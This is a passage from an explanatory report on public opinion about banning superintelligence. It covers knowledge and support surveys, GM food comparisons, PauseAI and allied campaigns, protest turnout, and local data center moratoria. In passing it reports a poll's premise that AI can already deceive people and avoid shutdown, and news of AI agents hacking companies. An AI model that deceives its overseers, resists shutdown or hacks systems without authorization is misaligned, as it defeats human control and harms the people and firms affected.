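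People who claimed advanced or expert knowledge had views closer to those of low scorers. 46% of them supported unrestricted development, as did 39% of daily users and 52% of people who work in AI. Among adults who wanted superhuman AI to go ahead, 36% said their knowledge was advanced or expert, but only about a fifth were high scorers, going by the figures in the table. So at least one in six of these adults claimed more knowledge than their test score supported.

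Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT users showed similar overconfidence. They generally overestimated how well they had done on tasks with the chatbot's help, and those who considered themselves more AI-literate overestimated more. Surveys that ask people how much they know about AI may therefore be measuring confidence.

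The test's main weakness is that its sponsor wrote it. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against superintelligence, and it counted as knowledge the belief that AI can already deceive people and avoid shutdown. People who believe those things will score higher and also worry more, so part of the link between knowledge and opposition is built into the test. An AI engineer might also lose points by arguing that a model doesn't "deceive" in the ordinary sense. These two questions can't explain the whole link, because a person could get both wrong and still score high. But a test written by a neutral group, with questions about how AI works as well as what it can do, would be much better evidence.

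### Overconfident opponents of genetically modified food

The best-known evidence that strong opponents of a technology misunderstand it comes from research on genetically modified food. In *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least*, Fernbach, Light and colleagues (2019) asked 501 American adults how much they opposed such food, how concerned they were about it, and how well they thought they understood it. The participants then judged whether 15 statements about science, such as "Electrons are smaller than atoms", were true. Being more confident raised their score when they were right and lowered it when they were wrong.

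People who were more strongly opposed scored lower on the test but rated their own understanding higher. Each additional point of opposition on a seven-point scale went with a test score 1.35 points lower, on a scale from −45 to 45, and a self-rating about a quarter of a point higher, out of seven. The most extreme opponents would score about 8 points lower on the test than people with no opposition. The difference is clear but not enormous, and many opponents must have known more science than many supporters.

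Fernbach and colleagues also checked whether opponents simply had other objections, such as harm to animals or the power of large companies, that have little to do with scientific knowledge. In a further study, 73% gave food safety or health as their main reason, and the pattern was the same in this group. The researchers also found the pattern for gene therapy, but not for climate change, where people's views follow their politics. In France and Germany, strong opponents also thought they understood more, but the fall in their test scores was not statistically significant.

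Other researchers have confirmed only parts of this. Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues (2023), in *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, surveyed more than 2,000 randomly selected British adults about genetics. Strong supporters and strong opponents both tended to think they understood the science well, but only the supporters were right. Confidence may therefore strengthen people's views without determining which side they take. *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* reports that people who thought they knew more were more likely to agree that the food is safe, which conflicts with the finding about overconfident opponents. The paper does agree with Fernbach and colleagues that people who actually knew more were more accepting.

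The closest equivalent for AI is the Future of Life Institute's poll, which found the opposite pattern. People who wanted superhuman AI to go ahead tended to claim expertise and do worse on the test. The comparison is loose, because one test covered general science and the other AI's abilities, but it is still a good reason not to assume that the strongest opponents of AI resemble the strongest opponents of genetically modified food.

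### Does learning about AI change people's views?

Experiments are better evidence than a single survey here, because people who know more about AI also differ in age, education and much else. Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues ran one in Norway in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT (*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector*, 2024). They asked participants to consider three ways the government could use AI: to decide where refugees settle, which people on sick leave to invite to a meeting about returning to work, and which prisoners to parole. One group of 118 people read about these uses, discussed them in small groups and questioned experts, while a control group of 89 did not.

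Learning made people more favorable. Support on a seven-point scale rose 0.85 to 1 point more in the first group than in the control group, according to the study's supplementary material. On parole, the average rose from 3.6 (slightly opposed) to 4.5 (slightly in favor).

This result is the best support for the knowledge deficit model, but it concerns specific tools that officials would use to make decisions. A person can learn that a parole algorithm is less alarming than it sounds and still be just as worried about superintelligence. The participants were also better educated than the people who were invited but didn't take part, with 61% having been to college or university compared with 36%.

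Informed people seem to want conditions on riskier uses of AI. In a public forum on AI agents organized by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, participants favored using agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. After discussion, they were open to the riskier tasks if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent finalizes an action. In the University of Maryland's survey, three-quarters of Americans supported a treaty banning autonomous weapons after reading arguments on both sides. Neither exercise tested support for a ban on more powerful AI, so a good briefing might still lower it.

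Surveys also suggest that the effect of knowledge depends on what AI is used for. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reviews studies in which people with more knowledge or experience of AI usually see fewer risks and more benefits. In one study, these people were more supportive of self-driving vehicles and surgery by AI, but not of autonomous weapons. The kind of knowledge also matters. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) found that people who understood more about the ethics of AI were slightly less accepting of its use.

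Some evidence suggests that knowing less about AI makes it more attractive. Tully and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it, perhaps because it seems magical to them. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) reanalyzes part of their data and finds a narrower effect: these people were more likely to have tried several of the less common AI products.

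Using AI is more clearly linked to liking it than to opposing a ban. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025), based on more than 10,000 Americans, reports that the most frequent users have highly positive opinions, but only 6% of adults used AI daily in their personal lives. In the 2023 survey that Bullock and colleagues analyzed, how often people encountered AI or news about it correlated at 0.49 with trust in AI products, but only −0.12 with support for a ban. The second correlation accounts for just over 1% of the variation in support.

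AI researchers know far more about AI than the public does, and they are less supportive of bans. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 66% of researchers disagreed that governments should ban AI with experiences of its own, 25 points more than among the public. But 46% of researchers thought such AI would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without experiences, only 13 points fewer than among the public. Knowing more about the risk is therefore probably not the only reason researchers oppose a ban; a ban could also end their work.

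Opponents of AI argue that people turn against it as they learn more about it. Wilkins (2026), in *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out*, points out that 70% of Americans now call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, 6 points more than in 2024, while the share who think it does more harm than good has risen. But the fact that both rose doesn't show that one caused the other, especially when people are rating their own knowledge. And hostility to AI fell between 2023 and 2025, when millions of people were trying chatbots for the first time.

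### Errors, forecasts and values

People who want AI banned may have a fact wrong, or they may differ from opponents of a ban in what they expect to happen or what they care about. Better information about today's AI would correct only the factual errors.

Some errors could affect support for a ban, such as the database misconception and mistaken claims about how much water data centers use. Some people also misjudge what a ban would do, and might not support one as strict as the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, which would also restrict new models comparable to today's.

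But many of the reasons people give for distrusting AI are accurate. When Civiqs asked how AI is unsafe, the most common answer, at 21%, was that it makes mistakes and produces false information. One respondent called it "a machine designed to give answers that look right", which describes a language model much more accurately than calling it a database does. Distrust was almost the same among people with different levels of education. About 65% of people without a college degree did not trust AI to be safe, compared with 64% of those with a postgraduate degree.

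Only 8% of the answers were mainly about AI becoming autonomous, as in *Terminator*. That fear is a forecast, and nobody can yet know whether it is right. By contrast, scientists largely agreed that genetically modified food was safe. Fernbach and colleagues cite a survey in which 88% of scientists, but only 37% of the public, considered it safe to eat. Scientists have no such agreement about superintelligence. People who fear extinction may turn out to be wrong, but they haven't misunderstood the science, since leading AI scientists have also warned of it.

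People who agree on the facts and on what AI is likely to do can still disagree about a ban because their values differ. Suppose two people think superintelligence has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a good chance of curing many diseases. One may want a ban because the harm could never be undone, while the other may think too many people would die because of the delay. Palm and colleagues describe the first position as the precautionary principle, under which nobody should go ahead with something new until they are reasonably convinced it is safe. Most Americans who would wait for proof that superhuman AI is safe are asking for roughly that, and teaching them how a chatbot works would not provide the proof.

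## Who campaigns for a ban, and does campaigning change minds?

A few nonprofits and volunteer networks campaign for a ban on superintelligence. Unions, artists and religious groups also want AI curbed, but for other reasons. The largest rally for a halt drew about 1,000 people, although tens of millions of Americans would say in a poll that they want one. Campaigners may be able to persuade people who come to listen, but news about AI seems to have brought them far more supporters.

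### Groups that fear superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute has more than 35 full-time staff in the United States and Europe and over 70,000 newsletter subscribers. It works mainly through open letters, polls and well-known supporters. Its Statement on Superintelligence made news in October 2025 partly because of who signed it, as the Bloomberg headline *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) suggests.

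Many of the signatories seldom agree on anything else. Hardin lists the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, along with five Nobel laureates. The Future of Life Institute also names the musicians Kate Bush and Grimes, seven former members of Congress, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* adds Paolo Benanti, the Pope's adviser on AI. Such different people probably found the text easier to sign because it is one sentence long and leaves out enforcement measures they might not agree on, such as a limit on how many chips a person may own.

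The Machine Intelligence Research Institute supplies much of the detail on how a ban would work, including the draft treaty with those chip limits. Its president, Nate Soares, co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title sums up the institute's reason for wanting a ban. ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to ban superintelligence, focuses on briefing politicians.

PauseAI is the main protest group. Joep Meindertsma set it up as a chat server in 2023, and it has grown into a federation of more than 15 national groups, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by da Rui and PauseAI's chief executive, Fournes. By mid-2026, about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. The group had spent less than $600,000 in three years, or roughly $200,000 a year, and had enough money to last until October. Fournes and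 da Rui estimate that it needs $300,000 a year to keep going and about $1 million to grow as planned.

PauseAI publicly calls for what amounts to a conditional ban, a binding treaty that would halt advanced general-purpose AI until developers know how to keep superintelligent systems under control. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller (2026), who directs the British chapter, describes how this might work. An international agency would decide when companies could safely build more powerful systems, and any sufficiently large group of countries could veto the release of a superhuman one. Miller thinks countries afraid of missing out on AI's benefits could use the veto to bargain for a fair share.

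Most of PauseAI's work is conventional lobbying. Volunteers email politicians using a tool that produces a personalized message in under a minute, and the German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. PauseAI US, a separate organization, trains volunteers and sends them to meet the staff of their own representatives and senators, according to its announcement of *PauseCon US*. The strategy is to give politicians a reason to act on what experts have already told them. At a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group but asked for more public support.

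Stop AI, a small group in California, wants a permanent ban and uses civil disobedience, such as blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. PauseAI avoids such tactics. Its marches are meant to show politicians how many voters care, according to da Rui and Fournes, who worry that a reputation for rebellion would make the group less credible to everyone else.

### Allies with other reasons

Many people who march against AI are mainly worried about the harms it already causes, rather than superintelligence. PauseAI UK organized its February 2026 march in London with Pull the Plug, a new group focused on those existing harms, and Miller says the two were represented in equal numbers. Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* lists misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage. It calls for democratic oversight and regulation, and for unplugging "Big Tech's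 undemocratic control of AI" rather than AI itself.

One marcher, in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), had almost the opposite concerns. The writer expected superintelligence to kill everyone but was otherwise optimistic about AI, and called worry about its water use "dumb". Someone from Pull the Plug might have joined the same march because of that water use.

Other coalitions are just as mixed:

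- Unions and religious groups signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI. They include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and PauseAI signed it as well.
- Climate, women's and youth groups and a nurses' union were partners in a U.S. walkout on October 20, 2026, according to Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. Their slogan was "Freeze AI Now", and they wanted the public to decide AI's future instead of technology executives.
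- Artists have organized over copyright, jobs and creative control, as IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* (2026) reports.
- Online video makers with more than 300 million subscribers between them lead Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a pledge calling for a global slowdown through international agreements. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, planned to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

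More than 1,200 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta, have also asked the U.S. government to help build the means to slow AI development (Nolan, 2026).

All these groups think a few companies have too much say over AI, but they disagree about what would solve the problem. Proof that a superintelligent system was safe would meet PauseAI's main condition, but an actor could still lose work to that system. Paying artists for the use of their work would satisfy some illustrators but would not reduce the risk of extinction. The coalition could therefore split if a government offered one group what it wanted.

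PauseAI's leaders also see a danger that their organization will drift into opposing AI in general. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, replying to da Rui and Fournes, estimated that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. The federation therefore licenses its name to each chapter and can withdraw the license. But it also recruits through those other concerns. Its 2026 campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" starts with employment and moves on to catastrophe. In France, the campaign led to more than 1,000 emails to decision-makers and demonstrations in three cities.

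### How big is the movement?

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* listed 71,390 signatures in July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. Most people signed within about a month of the launch, when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 signatures.

In the institute's own poll, 30% of American adults, or about 80 million people, said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Even if every signature came from an American adult, fewer than one in a thousand American adults would have signed.

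Turnout at protests is smaller still. More than 300 people joined the London march in February, according to PauseAI (2026), which called it the largest protest ever to focus specifically on AI. In March, nearly 200 people marched between the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) gives figures for two later protests.

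| Date in 2026 | Protest | Turnout | Demand | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 28 | London march by PauseAI UK, Pull the Plug and others | More than 300 | Company heads should publicly support a pause | PauseAI |
| March | San Francisco march, "Stop the AI Race" | Nearly 200 | Each company should commit to pausing if the others do | Tech Newsday |
| November 21 | PauseAI rally | About 1,000 | A halt until safety measures and democratic controls are in place | Mills |
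| December 5 | London march by Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug | Hundreds | State controls on AI and the growth of data centers | Mills |

These protests are small but growing. Only two people came to PauseAI UK's first one, in 2023, and Miller estimates that attendance has doubled about every seven months since the chapter began. A commenter on that article objected that only about 150 of the February marchers came for a pause, and that the comparable figures for earlier protests were about 20, 20 and 40. Even by that count, attendance doubled every nine or ten months on average, although most of the growth came with the February march. The November rally was larger than either rate would predict, since even doubling every seven months from 300 would have produced only about 700 people by then.

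Miller also imagines a march of a million people in London after an AI disaster. Growing from 1,000 people to a million would take ten more doublings, or almost six years at one doubling every seven months. The same commenter estimated a roughly 0.5% chance that such a march would happen and influence the government, by multiplying a 50% chance that the growth continues, a 10% chance of a disaster that brings out enough people, and a 10% chance that the government responds.

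### Why do so few supporters take part?

The first reason is that most people care less about AI than about other issues. Voters in one September 2026 poll ranked it last of 13 issues. In Battiston and colleagues' study, most people wanted politicians to intervene, but only 3% signed the real petition. Many of the 80 million people who reject superhuman AI have probably never seen the Statement, and answering a pollster's call takes less initiative than finding a petition.

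Protesting also takes time and can be embarrassing. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's research on Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi. Everyone who applied believed in the cause. Those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in having friends who were taking part and experience of organizing, and much less in how strongly they felt. If the same is true of AI, polls that measure how worried people are will poorly predict how many will march. The few who do commit can give up a lot. Benjamin Schmidt, who helps lead PauseAI Germany, abandoned a doctorate in bioinformatics to become an activist, according to the Walsroder Zeitung's *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* ("Why worry about AI drives only a few people onto the streets", 2026).

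Fournes, who used to work in quantitative finance, compares politicians to investment managers. Clients forgive a manager who loses money along with the whole market, but leave one who loses money when others don't. In Fournes's view, a politician who warns about superintelligence before colleagues do takes the same kind of risk, and a large movement would reduce it.

Campaigners against superintelligence also lack an obvious target. No single official can grant a worldwide treaty, and the San Francisco marchers asked each company for a promise that would take effect only if its rivals made it too. Opponents of a data center, by contrast, can go to the local board that decides on the permit.

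### Does campaigning change minds?

The most direct evidence comes from a talk Soares gave at Harvard University on March 11, 2026. Kestin and Soares gave the audience the same survey before and after the event (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 completed both surveys.

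The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, if companies proceed largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. The average estimate, using the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. The largest changes were among those who knew least about the subject.

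| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The result for experts is based on two people. The change among newcomers is substantial, but the study had no comparison group, so some of it could come from spending an hour thinking about the question. People may also have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, although their answers were anonymous. They also rated their earlier familiarity only after the event. Those who had just learned a lot might have underestimated how much they knew before, which would make newcomers seem easier to persuade than they are.

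The audience was also unusual, because its median estimate was already about 50% before the talk, ten times the median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The second survey came immediately after the talk, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. Soares, who gave the talk, was also one of the researchers.

The share of respondents who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%. This is the result most relevant to support for a ban, but the survey didn't ask about bans or safety standards, and someone who strongly agrees could still prefer standards to a ban.

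Larger experiments with more typical participants were less encouraging. In Hoes and Gilardi's study, headlines about extinction changed beliefs only slightly. In the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, messages about jobs did better than those about extinction, which fits PauseAI's choice to begin with jobs. An hour with a speaker who answers objections may well persuade a larger share of its audience than a headline does, but it reaches far fewer people.

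Real events seem to matter more than either. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days in September 2026, after news of AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. The group had been making much the same argument for three years. But signing up is easier than attending a rally. If 20,000 people joined and everyone at the November rally was one of them, only one in 20 attended.

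Miller had expected something like this. PauseAI UK doesn't regard persuading the public as its main strength, and Miller thinks people will change their minds mostly because of advances in AI. Its organizers aim to have local groups, training and a date for the next protest ready when people become worried. On that view, it is fair to judge the campaign by how many worried people it gets to act, and the November rally is better evidence of its success than any change in the polls.

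Violence could quickly undo such gains. PauseAI publicly cuts ties with anyone who advocates violence, according to da Rui and Fournes, who think an association with it could be catastrophic for the movement if the group were slow to respond. They are also wary of the "occasionally violence-infused ethos" of some opponents of AI.

### Objections to the campaigns

*Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026) dismisses recent protests in San Francisco, Poland and at an OpenAI office in Bellevue, Washington, as manufactured. Other skeptics suspect that warnings of extinction are marketing for AI companies, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. Miller told Foot that this suspicion was understandable but wrong, because many leading scientists share the concern about extinction.

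The campaigns depend on a small number of funders. PauseAI's international body has paid all the British chapter's costs, about £100,000 a year, and da Rui and Fournes want to hire a fundraiser so that PauseAI is "never again one grant away from closing". The Future of Life Institute gives money to the publisher of Transformer, which disclosed this when it covered the Statement. Readers should know about such links, but they are a poor explanation for public opinion, because PauseAI's budget is tiny and polls that no campaign paid for, such as Quinnipiac's, also find substantial support for a halt.

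A more serious criticism is that the campaigns frighten people about something that may never happen. Campaigners answer that people ought to be alarmed if the danger is real. Miller says PauseAI UK tries to use a measured tone and hopeful images, though it is hard to tell people calmly that they may all die. Whether the fear is justified depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be, which scientists still dispute. Meanwhile, it is fair to expect campaigners to tell audiences that many AI researchers put the risk far lower than Soares does.

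## Why has opposition gone furthest against data centers?

Data centers are easier to stop than the rest of the AI industry because each one needs permission from officials who answer to the people living nearby. Nearly 500 American towns, cities and counties had paused or banned them by October 2026, according to KGTV's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). New York and Texas have also held up approvals for many large projects.

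Opponents of data centers far outnumber campaigners against superintelligence. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that Data Center Watch, a research project of the company 10a Labs, has identified 843 groups in 49 states that oppose data centers. One petition against a single project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures, far more than the Statement on Superintelligence has.

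### Statewide pauses

New York became the first state to act when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order on July 14, 2026. News reports often describe it as a halt to construction, but it only stops one kind of permit. The law firm guide Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) sets out its terms:

- The state's environmental agency may not issue discretionary permits for data centers able to use 50 megawatts or more.
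- The order exempts data centers used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain research. It also exempts applications that the agency had deemed complete before July 14.
- Local permits are unaffected, so a project that needs only those can go ahead.
- The pause ends when another state agency finishes an environmental review. Hochul expects this to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline.

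More than 130 data centers already operate in New York, and the order does nothing to close them.

New York's legislature wanted something stricter. In June it passed a one-year moratorium on certain permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The bill would also create separate electricity and water rates for these data centers. A member of Governor Hochul's staff called the bill complicated and said an executive order was the fastest way to act. The bill was still on its way to the governor in early December, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (2026).

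In August, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered audits of all data centers seeking to connect to the state's power grid, and approvals stopped until the audits were complete (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). About 300 large projects could face delays, but the directive doesn't cover many others (KERA News, 2026, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*). Industry leaders praised the audits, while policy watchers doubted that they would do much to curb growth (Cobler, 2026, *Data center audit lacks specifics*). The industry's praise suggests that companies didn't expect to lose many projects.

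At least 14 states have introduced or considered statewide moratoria or similar restrictions, according to Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026), but Uptime Institute (2026) finds that most of the moratorium bills failed. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium until 2027 on new data centers of 20 megawatts or more. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town that had struggled since its mill closed, Fortune (2026) reports. In June, Pennsylvania's House passed a bill that would instead let local governments pause applications while they update their land-use rules, according to MeriTalk SLG.

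### Local pauses and canceled projects

Most local restrictions whose terms are known are temporary. Frederick County, Maryland, for example, stopped taking new applications until the end of 2026 so that officials could wait for a study. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) reports that many local officials say they want to use a pause to gather information and write rules. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that governments are increasingly acting before any developer has proposed a project. Some of the nearly 500 communities with restrictions may therefore not have stopped any data center.

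Counts of canceled projects measure the effect better, though the trackers' figures differ. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) has the highest figures, based on public records, local media and a survey of officials. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) reports the climate company Relae's count of projects that community opposition has stopped. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) also includes projects that opponents have only delayed.

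| Period in 2026 | What the tracker counts | Projects | Planned investment | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | Blocked or delayed | 75 | About $130 billion | Data Center Watch |
| April–June | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion | TechSpot |
| July–September | Stopped by community opposition | 16 | Not given | Johnson |
| July–September | Canceled after sustained local opposition | Not given | About $130 billion | Heatmap |
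| January–September | Canceled after sustained local opposition | Not given | At least $260 billion | Heatmap |

*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives a third-quarter estimate of $64 billion, about half of Heatmap's. Heatmap thinks its own figure is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose how much they plan to spend. But an announced investment reflects what a developer hoped to build, which may be more than it would have built.

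The trackers agree that opponents are stopping more projects than before. Relae counted 16, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. Data Center Watch found more projects blocked or stalled in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025, when it found 48. Heatmap estimates that about half the projects that met local opposition in 2026 were canceled.

### How many people oppose data centers?

In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll asked adults whether they would support or oppose "the building of an AI data center in your community". Sixty-five percent opposed it and 24% supported it. In another survey at about the same time, only 49% opposed new data centers in their area and 21% supported them, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026).

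Most of the difference comes from the answers people could choose. In Annenberg's survey 30% were neutral, while Quinnipiac asked only about support or opposition and 11% gave no opinion. Among people who took a side, the two results are close:

Quinnipiac: 65 ÷ (65 + 24) = 73% opposed

Annenberg: 49 ÷ (49 + 21) = 70% opposed

Quinnipiac also asked specifically about an "AI" data center and interviewed people by phone, whereas Annenberg's survey was mostly online. These differences seem to have had little effect on the balance of opinion. Quinnipiac's figure is better for judging which way people lean, and Annenberg's for judging how many definitely object. Thirty-one percent of adults in Annenberg's survey were strongly opposed, and they are probably the most likely to attend a public meeting.

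In an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centers in the United States, and even more opposed them in their own communities, according to Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026). People who only wanted to avoid living next to a data center would have no reason to oppose one elsewhere in the country, so the opposition must have other causes too.

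Majorities of both parties (78% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans) and of every generation were opposed in Quinnipiac's poll. Gen Z was the most opposed, at 74%. Support was highest in households earning more than $200,000, but 56% of them were still opposed. A local politician who refuses a data center therefore runs little risk of offending most voters of either party.

### Electricity bills, water and AI itself

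Quinnipiac read opponents of data centers a list of three reasons and let them choose more than one. Seventy-two percent chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. None of the three was about AI, so a person who opposed a data center because AI might take jobs could not give that reason. The poll shows that local effects matter to most opponents, but not how many also object to AI.

Other polls suggest that both motives are common. In the October poll, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, while about two-thirds opposed new data centers, so at least roughly a tenth of adults must oppose the buildings without thinking AI is bad for society. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, about a third of the opposition to local data centers disappeared when the AI inside had to meet safety and other requirements, so some of that opposition was probably about AI rather than the site.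 The remaining two-thirds could include people worried about the site and people who dislike AI however strictly the government regulates it.

The worry about electricity bills is reasonable. A large data center may need new transmission lines and substations, and a utility can spread the cost over all its customers unless regulators make the data center pay. Fortune (2026) reports that a resident opposing one project told local media that the cost "goes to the people, the consumers of the utility". Hochul cited the same concern as a reason for the New York order, according to Foley & Lardner.

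A data center could lower other customers' bills if it paid for its own connection and a share of the existing grid's costs. The separate rates in the New York legislature's bill are an attempt to limit rises in customers' utility costs without a permanent ban. But in Annenberg's survey, only 14% thought AI's effect on household utility costs would be positive.

The risk to water supplies is harder to judge in general because it depends on the location and the cooling system. A town with a shrinking aquifer has much more reason to refuse a data center than one beside a large lake. Some data centers cool their equipment by evaporating water, which then has to be replaced. Closed-loop systems recirculate the same water, and operators promote them as a way to use less. Critics reply that even efficient systems can strain local supplies when a site is big enough, according to TechSpot. Closed-loop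 cooling can also require more electricity, so reducing water use may add to the worry about electricity bills.

### How a local refusal happens

People can see a data center, whereas a new AI model reaches them as a software update. The largest data centers cover more than a million square feet. Residents may not learn what a developer is planning until late, and those who find out late have one more reason to distrust the developer. Jackson and Bernard report that Cuyahoga County, Ohio, advises local officials to watch for applications with vague descriptions such as "light industrial".

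Neighbors then compare what they would gain and lose. They would live with the construction and noise, and perhaps pay more for electricity, while most people who use the AI would live somewhere else. The main local benefits are jobs and taxes. In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% of supporters gave jobs as a reason and 53% gave taxes. But a finished data center employs few people for its size, so few local voters can expect to work there. Local Progress' *No Buildout for Billionaires* (2026), a guide for local officials who want to restrict data centers, argues that the promised economic benefits rarely appear. Places that badly need investment may weigh the benefits differently. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium because of what one former mill town stood to gain.

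A data center developer usually needs a zoning change or a permit from a local board. Its members only have to decide whether the building belongs on that land, not whether AI is good for humanity. A few hundred angry residents can fill a hearing and threaten the members' reelection, while people elsewhere who would benefit from the AI have no vote there. Local Progress urges officials to replace quick approvals with strict standards and public scrutiny, because companies depend on getting permission before a community has fully assessed the risks.

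Developers can sometimes build a data center even after a local board votes against it. In 2025 the developer Related Digital asked Saline Township, Michigan, to rezone farmland for a data center. Residents objected, and the township board voted against the change. The developer sued, arguing that the township was unlawfully excluding data centers. The board settled, allowing the project in return for payments to the community and limits on noise and water use. Construction of the $16 billion project began weeks after the vote against it, according to Fortune's *Communities are blocking billions in data centers* (2026).

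Saline's residents opposed the data center in large numbers and their board agreed with them, but a small township can't easily afford a long lawsuit against a company with billions of dollars at stake. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) reports that other developers have also sued over refusals and won some early victories. A moratorium that applies to every developer while officials write new rules may be easier to defend in court than a refusal aimed at one project, which could be another reason so many places have chosen moratoriums.

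### Do local bans slow AI down?

The cancellations are large but amount to a small share of what developers plan to build. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* counts 3,146 American projects, worth about $3 trillion, due to begin construction between 2026 and 2030. Heatmap's $260 billion equals about 9% of that. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that projects canceled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity, while analysts expect American data centers to need 106 gigawatts by 2035.

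A canceled project may also reappear elsewhere. A developer that one county turns away can apply in the next or, in New York, design a data center just under 50 megawatts. Training is particularly easy to move, because a company can train a model wherever there is enough power, even far from the people who will use it. The totals for canceled investment don't subtract projects that developers build on another site, so they overstate how much computing power the industry has lost.

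Moving a data center project elsewhere is getting harder. Groups in almost every US state now oppose data centers, and Data Center Watch has found similar campaigns in Europe, Australia and South Africa. Heatmap estimates that about $1 trillion of planned investment faces sustained or meaningful local opposition. Some developers plan their own power plants to rely less on the grid, but TechSpot notes that these can provoke further opposition, especially if they burn natural gas.

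Delays may matter more than cancellations. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that most of the troubled projects tracked by the research firm Sightline were late rather than canceled as of February 2026. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 had been delayed, though not necessarily by local opposition. A company that waits a year for a site can still train its next model in its existing data centers, but it will have less computing power for new models and customers.

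Local refusals have probably raised the cost of AI and delayed some of its growth, without stopping companies from developing more powerful systems. Statewide pauses could have a larger effect if more states adopted them. New York alone had requests from data centers for nearly 12 gigawatts of grid connections in May 2026, although developers may never build some of those projects. A national moratorium like the one Sanders drafted would prevent companies from moving projects to another state, but they could still build abroad.

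## How did public opposition restrict genetically modified crops?

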